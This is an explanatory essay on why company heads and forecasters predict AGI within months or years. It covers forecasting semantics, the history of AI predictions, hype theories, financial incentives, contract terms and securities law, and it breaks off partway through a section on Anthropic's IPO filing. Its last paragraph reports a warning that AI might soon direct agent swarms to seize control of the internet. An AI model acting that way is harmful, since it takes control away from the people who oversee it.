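# Why people keep predicting AGI within months or a few years

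## What a short AGI prediction says, and who has made them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for it. Computer scientists have predicted its arrival since the 1950s. Since about 2023, the heads of the largest AI companies and some independent forecasters have predicted it within a few years, and occasionally within months.

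During a livestream on 28 October 2025, someone asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, when AGI would happen. Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, and gave a date for something narrower, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The lead time (the gap between the day of a prediction and the date it names) was a little under two and a half years.

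Three months later Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that what he calls powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". That would put it between January 2027 and January 2028. He added that it could also be considerably further out.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he had said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it would take three to five, give or take one. Between April and October, the latest date implied by his predictions moved from the spring of 2031 to the autumn of 2029.

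All of these are early dates, which here means predictions that AGI will arrive within about five years of when they are made. People were making such predictions before 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) pointed out that the heads of the same three companies had each predicted AGI within five years.

### What a named year can mean

A forecaster who says "AGI in 2027" may be summarizing a belief spread over many years, and there is more than one way to reduce that belief to a single year. Suppose that, writing in 2025, she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The remaining 50% covers later decades and a small chance that AGI never arrives. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2030. Both are fair summaries,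 but she thinks it only 20% likely that AGI will exist by the end of 2027.

The mode often falls earlier than the median in forecasts like this, because AGI can't arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. Readers have confused the two. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

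Some people mention a year for AGI without thinking it the most likely one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, acknowledged to the news agency AFP that Altman and Amodei might be "quite optimistic" and that AGI might come much later (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He still wanted people to take the possibility seriously, and compared it to a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030, which we would surely do some planning for. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 10%, then "AGI might come by 2030" is true and worth acting on, even though there is a 90% chance that it won't. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that would be very weak evidence about whether 10% was the right estimate.

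A date can also be a target. Altman introduced the March 2028 date with "our goal is". In the version quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said only that OpenAI thought a nearer milestone, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, was "plausible". Managers set targets partly to make people hurry, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a failed forecast.

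Some listeners take a short AGI prediction as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". On this reading, the predicted year is meant to attract attention, so there is little reason to ask whether it is a median or a mode.

The same author can shift between several of these meanings within a page. Amodei writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away, then that there is a "decent chance" of this and a "very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years. He also writes that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. These statements are compatible, since the last depends on a trend that he says is not certain to hold. But readers who each see only one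 of them quoted will get very different ideas of how sure he is.

### AGI, powerful AI and the automated researcher

People who make these predictions differ in what they expect as well as in how confident they are. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Amodei's "powerful AI" is more demanding in most respects. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for hours, days or weeks. It would also run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It doesn't need a body, though, so physical jobs such as plumbing might still need people.

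Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His deadline falls between February and August 2027.

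The first claim here is that a model will be able to do a lawyer's task. The second is that law firms will hand the task over, which may happen years later or not at all. Amodei separates the two in a footnote. He thinks AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but expects the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs to take one to five. Press reports sometimes merge the two. In the account by Fortune (2026), Suleyman's prediction about tasks became a prediction that law and business graduates would be "out of luck" in 18 months.

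Altman's milestone is narrower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as AI that does clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The full AI researcher of 2028 would handle entire research projects on its own, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025). AI could reach that point without being much good at law or marketing. The milestone matters to forecasters because such a system could speed up the work on everything else, perhaps as far as superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at nearly everything.

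The word AGI has become loose enough to cover the present. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Seven weeks later Hassabis still predicted that AGI was two to three years away. OpenAI and Hassabis could agree on everything current models do and still make these statements if they define AGI differently. A prediction is therefore hard to use without its author's definition of AGI.

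### Seventy years of dates

The field got its name from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language. People often retell this as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer, but even the actual forecast was far too hopeful. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called it "wildly inaccurate", but also judged that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

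Bolder predictions followed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists all of these. It also lists the most quoted prediction of the period, Minsky's from 1970 that there would be a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". A journalist at *Life* magazine reported that prediction, and Minsky later said that he had not put it that way. The website includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions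 fail.

AI lost much of its funding twice. In the mid-1970s, the British and American governments cut their support, in Britain after a damning official review by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the late 1980s, the market for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, collapsed. Researchers call these periods AI winters, and unmet promises were one of several causes.

Later predictions tended to have longer lead times. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities within about 22 years, by 2010. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median answer for when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing was about 2040, nearly three decades away. Predictions of two or three years became common among company heads only after 2023, when chatbots had made AI's progress visible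 to the public.

### What AI can do in December 2026

That history does not make a predicted date of 2028 absurd. As of December 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write much of the code at the companies that build them, and they complete software and research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

OpenAI reached its research-intern goal on schedule in September 2026, about ten months after Altman called it plausible. According to figures OpenAI published with the news, its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

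People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how quickly agents will take over the work that people still do.

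Progress has also been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that company leaders had slightly overestimated it, while AI researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) had all underestimated it.

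Some serious people disagree with these predictions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But someone could think that and still expect AGI soon by another route, so the survey is weaker evidence against early dates than it first appears.

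### Why someone believes a thing, and whether it is true

Much of the argument over early AGI dates is about the predictors' motives and social circles, such as a founder having shares to sell or a forecaster's friends all saying 2028. Such claims may be correct, but they only address why someone holds a belief. Whether AGI will arrive in 2028 depends on chips, algorithms and data, not on anyone's reasons for expecting it. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy.

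The early history of AI shows how badly a forecaster's credentials can mislead. The Dartmouth group included some of the best-qualified people alive, while their most famous critic, Hubert Dreyfus, was a philosopher from outside the field who antagonised nearly everyone in it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's, but that his proved more reliable.

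A forecaster's motives affect how much a listener should learn from a prediction. Suppose a listener gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, then hears a founder predict an early date. If founders would say this 90% of the time when AGI is near and just as often when it isn't, she should stay at 20%. If they would say it only 60% of the time when AGI isn't near, she should go up to about 27%. Neither case gives her a reason to go below 20%. Showing that a founder would say "two years" regardless means that his prediction isn't evidence, but it doesn't weaken any of the other evidence.

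Forecasters' motives are also hard to judge from the outside. Barfield quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. If so, company staff would predict earlier dates than academics even if salaries had no effect on anyone's views.

People explain early AGI predictions in five ways. Sociologists of technology treat a predicted date as a promise that draws money, researchers and political attention to a field and keeps them there. A blunter explanation is that investors and customers reward founders who say AGI is close. Psychologists can point to ordinary errors of judgement, such as expecting one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have. Others argue that a date can spread through the small AI community because respected members believe it. Finally, people who predict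 early dates may simply be reporting the fast progress they see. All five explanations could apply to Amodei, who runs a company that needs capital, works among people who expect AGI soon, and can cite ten years of rising measurements to support his view.

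## The view that early dates are promises that hold a field together

Some sociologists study how predictions about a new technology shape its funding, research and rules before they consider whether the predictions are true. Their field, the sociology of expectations, took shape in the 1990s, and Borup, Brown and colleagues wrote a journal editorial about it in 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the approach as looking at the future rather than into it. A sociologist applying it to AGI would study who has acted differently because Hassabis predicted 2028 or 2029, and would set aside whether he is right.

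### From promise to requirement

Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people convert promises into requirements. In *Forceful Futures* (2000), he added that once people accept that a technology will be able to do something, they begin to treat that statement as a reason to act rather than a description to check later.

Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, went through this process in the 1990s, and Brown and Michael interviewed people who had taken part. New ways of adding human genes to animals seemed to remove the main obstacle, rejection by the patient's immune system. One British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. A drug company invested heavily, partly because transplant patients would need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the research. The regulatory committee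 included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because people expected whole organs rather than cells for treating the brain. Researchers then got past the first immune barrier and found that there were others.

By that stage it is hard to withdraw, because a company would have to write off its investment and officials would have to explain what they spent the money on. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises can make a new technology seem necessary. This may be partly because so many people are already counting on it.

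Funders can need a promise as much as the people who ask them for money. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity in the late 1980s. Physicists who were short of money could use the coverage to bargain with funders, and policy makers could use it to justify what they funded.

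In Audétat's account, a promise protects a project for a while, and then its backers want a result. The result can fall well short of the promise, provided it persuades them to pay for another round. OpenAI's dates fit this pattern. Altman set one goal for September 2026 and a much larger one for March 2028, and meeting the first gave the company's backers a reason to stay for the second. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also defined AGI itself by a concrete requirement, at least $100 billion in profits.

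### Why a near date works better than a distant one

A prediction of AGI in 2060 gives almost nobody a reason to act this year. A student can specialise in something else, and a government can leave the matter to its successors. A prediction of 2028 falls within a doctorate or a parliamentary term, so anyone who waits may be too late. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the publicity around ChatGPT, Bareis (2026) notes that promoters of a technology often present the opportunity as about to close.

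In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". The earlier date made AI a problem for the current budget rather than a future one, which was convenient for a budget speech whether or not the date proved right. Bareis reports that NGOs and scientists criticised her for hyping up AI. But given AI's results in mathematics by the end of 2026, her date has held up much better than her critics expected.

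Researchers also feel pressure to promise more, sooner. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that funders who expect quick returns give researchers an incentive to exaggerate the speed of their work. The best first-hand evidence comes from *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a University of Edinburgh thesis that draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in the UK, mostly conducted from 2017 to 2019. Many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding.

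One interviewee, a roboticist, described a colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and others told him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. The reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve the proposal without speech recognition, so the exaggeration started with them. This example concerns a grant, not AGI, but it suggests that the people who make promises are not solely to blame for overpromising.

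Another interviewee, who had worked on AI in the 1980s, thought it unfair to treat the famous early forecasts by Simon, Newell and others as predictions. He called them "motivational statements", meant to make listeners want to take part, and added that if you soften or qualify such a statement, "it just doesn't have the impact". If he is right, researchers who want to recruit people have a reason to leave out the hedges that would make their forecasts accurate. A third interviewee thought instead that the early researchers had made their predictions sincerely, out of excitement, and had then written them into grant applications before discovering how hard the problems were. On his account, the predictions were honest mistakes that still had the social effects of promises.

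It is less clear that the theory predicts early dates in particular. Naming a near date is risky because people will still remember the prediction when the date arrives. Brown and Michael also describe an opposite pressure, in which fiercer competition pushes companies to stake their claims further into the future, out of their rivals' sight. A sociologist could therefore also have explained a prediction by Amodei that powerful AI would arrive in 2050.

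### AGI as hype

Belsunces Gonçalves tries to resolve this tension by arguing that AGI's promoters present it as near and distant at the same time. The near dates justify investment and light regulation now, while the distant ones mean the promoters don't have to deliver soon. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", a long-running promise to transform civilisation. It depends on so many uncertainties that people can hardly check it now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and soon fades.

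The evidence is a series of statements and documents from prominent figures in AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would earn. The other five concern its consequences, from geopolitics to human extinction. The examples about timing include a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Others are Altman's September 2024 reference to "a few thousand days" until superintelligence and Hassabis's June 2025 statement that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

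This paper is theoretical, and the statements illustrate its argument better than they test it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. Checking that would require comparing a series of dates from the same person with the funding rounds. The idea also fits some predictions much better than others. "A few thousand days" could mean six years or twenty, so it is very hard to prove wrong. But someone who wanted to avoid being held to account would not have said "by March 2028," which is easy to prove wrong.

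Bareis used a more clearly defined set of sources: the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions from November 2022 to August 2024, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles selected from 866 search results. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and storylines and found four. Companies and commentators presented chatbots as if they contained knowledge. Journalists and users panicked about the chatbots' uncanny behaviour. The press portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle. Public figures spoke of AI in terms of apocalypse or salvation.

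The battle storyline came more from the newspaper than from the companies. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the *New York Times* that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. This supports Bareis's account, in which the few founders need journalists, politicians and an audience to spread the excitement. But the study can't show how much money moved because of the excitement, since, as Bareis acknowledges, it leaves out investment figures and stock prices.

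The study also can't show that the promises were exaggerated. Bareis defines hype as involving "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" claims about a technology's value, so anyone who calls a prediction hype has already judged it to be exaggerated. Bareis based that judgement partly on the view that language models are not designed for logic or factual truth. The models still make factual errors, but the point about logic is outdated. The study gives much better evidence of how claims about chatbots spread than of which ones were false.

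### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael use an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie to explain who believes a technological promise. Researchers are quite uncertain, because they have seen how messy the work is. People who use the results and have committed themselves to them are the least uncertain. Outsiders and competitors, who are furthest from the research, are uncertain again, often for moral, economic or political reasons. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

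Brown and Michael found signs of this in what they call a "small fieldwork snapshot". A researcher at the Roslin Institute expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls" as xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. A kidney surgeon who had also been disappointed by xenotransplantation expected stem cells to move quite quickly, reasoning that putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and using stem cells was not. People draw similarly opposed lessons from AI's failed predictions, which some take as a warning about every later date and others as a mistake specific to the old methods.

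If AI laboratories fit the pattern, the engineers who train the models should be less sure of a date like 2028 than the investors, customers and ministers who rely on them. Some of what Galanos heard fits this prediction. One specialist said he could find people in every industry who were counting on AI to solve their problems, "almost betting on it". Von der Leyen would also be one of the confident users.

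The heads of the companies are harder to place. Amodei and Hassabis are scientists who work very close to the research, so they should be among the doubters. Brown and Michael explain such cases by saying that a scientist who is raising money becomes a user of his own research, and can be cautious in one role and certain in the other. Amodei does hedge in some sentences and sound sure in others. But if we count scientists as entrepreneurs whenever they sound confident and as researchers whenever they hesitate, no statement could contradict the theory. To test the theory fairly, we would have to sort people into the two groups before asking them for their dates.

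AI's critics don't fit well either. They are supposed to be uncertain, but some are very sure of themselves. LeCun, for example, said that scaling up language models would fail to produce human-level AI.

Galanos thinks the pattern does hold for deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and cites an interviewee who said that the scientists behind these methods "don't quite fully understand" how they work. But an engineer may have no idea why a model improves with size and still be confident, from years of measurements, that the next one will be better. The interviewee was also a construction engineer who applied machine learning in his own field. That makes him a user of the technology, and according to the pattern, users should be certain.

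Even if the pattern holds, it describes how confident people are, not how accurate they are. People close to the work can be cautious and still be wrong. In Todd's comparison, AI researchers were among those who had underestimated recent progress. Galanos's interviewees were often cautious too. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one of them wrote to Galanos in a later message that the claims made for AI were beginning to deflate and that he expected a slowdown.

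### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of technological promises is the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner developed in the 1990s. In this model, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a peak, fall into a trough of disillusionment, and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what it is good for. Predictions of AGI within two years would then be a sign of the peak, and disappointment would soon follow.

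Researchers have criticised Gartner's curve. Bareis notes that Arie Rip, who supervised van Lente's thesis, called it a "folk theory" in 2006. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Dedehayir and Steinert's 2016 article as criticising it for being inaccurate and simplistic. Audétat adds that the curve helps organise the market in promises it is supposed to describe.

Brown and Michael point out that any model of this kind is circular. People judge a technology to be at an early stage partly because expectations are high, and then explain the high expectations by the early stage. Avoiding this would require measuring a technology's progress separately from what people say about it. It would also require choosing the technologies before knowing how they turned out, since famous successes will naturally end on a plateau. Audétat thinks that many more fields probably disappoint and fade from public attention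 than reach the market.

AI's history doesn't follow the curve very well. A medical AI researcher told Galanos that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, had gone through at least three peaks of hype, each followed by a slump, whereas Gartner's curve has only one peak. Galanos concludes that hype moves from one social group to another, often under a new name, instead of fading. If so, falling enthusiasm in one group, such as investors, would be weak evidence that expectations of AGI had collapsed in general. And since the curve doesn't fix how long each stage lasts, nobody in December 2026 can use it to determine whether the peak has passed or is ten years away.

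### Promises that come true

A promise that attracts money and talent may come true because it attracted them, so an early date is not necessarily a trick. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies planned their products around that rate, which helped keep the prediction accurate for decades.

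Some invented numbers show how this could work for AGI. Suppose the remaining research will cost $1 trillion and companies are spending $50 billion a year, so AGI is 20 years away. A founder announces that it is five years away. That is false when he says it, but if investors believe him and raise spending to $200 billion a year, AGI arrives in five years. If he had said three years and attracted the same money, he would have been wrong by two years but would still have brought AGI forward by 15 years.

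The example works only if money can remove the obstacles. In xenotransplantation, extra funding in the 1990s was not enough for researchers to overcome immune rejection in time. In AI, the link between spending and results has been unusually direct. OpenAI published research in 2020 suggesting that larger models performed better, and the success of ChatGPT seemed to confirm it. Promoters have since announced projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. If larger models and more experiments can overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI, early dates will have helped to bring it about. But the same spending may achieve much less if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had.

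The sociology of expectations doesn't establish which of these is the case, and its founders did not design it to. Brown and Michael insist on separating how people represent the future from what then happens, and they mention "recalcitrant materials" as one reason why promises fail. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers established in 2002, holds that early hype in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology is often vastly disproportionate to the outcome. That record, rather than the sociological theory, is a fair reason to start out sceptical of a new promise. But sociologists may have chosen to study these fields because the hype was so conspicuous, which would make failed promises look more common than they are.

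Cautious forecasts also fail. Audétat recalls that H. G. Wells published a novel in 1914 in which a new kind of bomb, based on atomic science, ends a world war in the middle of the century. When an interviewer asked Wells ten years later about technology based on the new physics, he said it might take centuries to produce anything concrete. Reading the novel in 1933 encouraged the physicist Leo Szilard to continue his work and later to warn that the Nazis might build such a bomb first. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945.

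## The view that founders name early dates because money rewards it

Some people explain early AGI dates by how they benefit the founders who name them, whereas sociologists of expectations study how such dates affect a whole field. Founders need investors, staff and customers, and a company that seems two years from AGI can attract all three more easily than one that seems twenty years away. On this view, founders name early dates because it pays, whatever they privately believe.

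### Who gains from an early date

Suppose that AGI will make a company worth $1 trillion on the day it arrives, and that an investor wants a return of 20% a year. She should pay up to $579 billion for the company if AGI is three years away, $335 billion if it is six years away, and $112 billion if it is twelve years away. A founder who persuades her to expect AGI in three years instead of six raises that limit by $244 billion. A real investor would also allow for the chance that AGI never arrives or that a rival builds it first, but she would still pay more if she expected AGI sooner.

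Fortune reported that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fortune, which put OpenAI's last valuation at $852 billion. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

It is hard to tell how much of this money the dates attracted. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to company filings cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue grew more than eightfold while the valuation grew about fivefold, so an investor with no opinion about AGI could have justified the higher price from sales alone.

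But the price also depends on future revenue. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least five times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An investor who expects powerful AI by 2028 will find such growth much easier to believe.

Early dates may also help with hiring. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The next month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Researchers who could get rich at any of these companies may choose the one where they expect their work to matter most.

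Companies also cite early dates when they ask governments for support. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027. A forecast of 2040 would have made that deadline hard to justify. The early date was useful to Anthropic, but it would have been just as useful if everyone at the company sincerely believed it.

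### Why honest founders might exaggerate

Suppose investors know that founders exaggerate, so they double every forecast. A founder honestly expects AGI in six years. If she says six, investors will assume twelve, and at the prices above her company will lose two-thirds of its value. So she says three, which investors double to six. If every founder does the same, investors are right to double the forecasts, and people who understand the custom are not misled on average. A newspaper reader or a minister who takes "three years" literally will think she expects AGI sooner than she does.

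The economist Jeremy Stein modeled a similar situation in 1989. In his model, managers boost this year's profits at the expense of later years, even though shareholders aren't fooled, because a manager who didn't would seem to be running a worse company. Jessica Taylor raised a related suspicion about AI forecasts in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*.

The outcome is less fair if founders differ. Suppose half of them expect AGI in three years and half in six, and in each group half tell the truth and half halve their estimate. An investor who hears "three years" is equally likely to be hearing an honest founder who expects three or an exaggerating one who expects six, so her best guess is four and a half. Investors are still right on average, but the honest founder gets too little money and the exaggerating one gets too much. Honest founders will then lose out unless they learn to exaggerate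 too.

This example doesn't explain why founders stop at three years. If nothing discouraged earlier dates, a founder could say eighteen months, and investors would double it to three years. Other founders would copy her, investors would start multiplying by four, and eventually the dates would carry no information. Something must deter founders from naming very early dates, and the obvious candidate is that they would soon have to explain why their predictions failed.

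The theory is also hard to test from public statements. A founder who expects AGI in three years and says so makes the same statement as one who expects it in six and says three. We would need private evidence to tell them apart, such as emails or the dates a company uses in its internal plans.

### Sincere optimism and deliberate understatement

There is good evidence that founders can be sincerely overconfident. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, a 1988 paper by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, reported a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of succeeding, and a third thought success was certain. Only 39% gave such good odds to other businesses like theirs. Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as the rest.

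The owners had little to gain from impressing the researchers, so they probably meant what they said. But they had already committed to their businesses, and Cooper and colleagues suggested that people may talk themselves into confidence after such a decision, so the survey can't show how optimistic they were beforehand. It also compared the odds owners gave themselves with the odds they gave others, not with what later happened to their businesses. The owners estimated their chances of success, not how long it would take.

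The best-known evidence for deliberate understatement comes from public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total. It compares the cost planners estimated when the government decided to build with the final cost. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The overrun averaged 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

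Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates of cost, and would shrink as planners gained experience. They concluded that the best explanation for the low estimates was that people lied to get governments to approve their projects.

That doesn't quite follow, because people can be sincerely too optimistic for decades. Other researchers, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, have objected that governments often change what they are building after the early estimate, so the two figures are for different projects.

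Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau objected in 2013 that the projects governments build would exceed their budgets on average even if every estimate were honest and the errors were as often too high as too low. Governments tend to approve projects that look cheap, and many of those look cheap because someone happened to underestimate the cost.

The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose twenty would-be founders make honest guesses centred on ten years, and investors fund only the four who say five years or less. Journalists interview the heads of funded companies, so the public hears only early dates. Investors' preferences would explain this even though no founder had changed their guess to please them.

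### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Microsoft therefore had a reason to dispute an early declaration.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Altman complained on a livestream the same day that the term AGI was overloaded.

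On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison concluded that, as far as he could tell, the AGI clause no longer applied (Willison, 2026), and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but other companies can now get one too.

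Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. A prediction alone would not have produced that saving, but a believable early date could have helped the company in negotiations, since a licence that may end in two years is worth less than one that may last for ten.

OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" in September, although after April 2026 such an announcement could no longer affect what it owed Microsoft. This contract was therefore probably not the main reason for OpenAI's talk of AGI, though investors and customers may have given it other financial reasons.

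### What US law lets a founder predict

Investors might sue a founder who sold them shares by predicting a date that turned out to be wrong. American judges dismiss some claims as "puffery", meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "AI will transform every industry" would probably count as puffery, but "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" might be too specific. A founder who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to be vague.

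The law also distinguishes sincere from insincere opinions. In a 2015 case about the drug-services company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue if the company didn't actually hold the opinion, or if it misled them by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion. Investors who sue may get to see the company's emails, which newspaper readers don't.

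Publicly traded companies have an additional defence, which Congress created in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors can't win a private lawsuit over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Read literally, the law protects even a forecast that the speaker doesn't believe, provided the warnings are good enough. It also doesn't require the company to update the forecast later.

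Microsoft and Google's parent company can use this defence for predictions that Suleyman and Hassabis make on their behalf. OpenAI can't, because its shares aren't publicly traded and it doesn't file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It may be able to use an older defence that judges developed, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which also relies on adequate warnings. Private companies can use this doctrine too, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable.

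Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, from the legal protection for company forecasts. A company therefore has less protection when it has most to gain from its predictions. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) explains that a company also faces stricter liability for false statements and omissions in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before the sale, than in some other filings. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

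### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's interviews

Anthropic came under these stricter standards on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for an IPO. If its leaders had been exaggerating, we might expect the filing to be noticeably more cautious than their interviews and essays.

In January, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his September warning that AI might, in as little as six months to a year, be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet.

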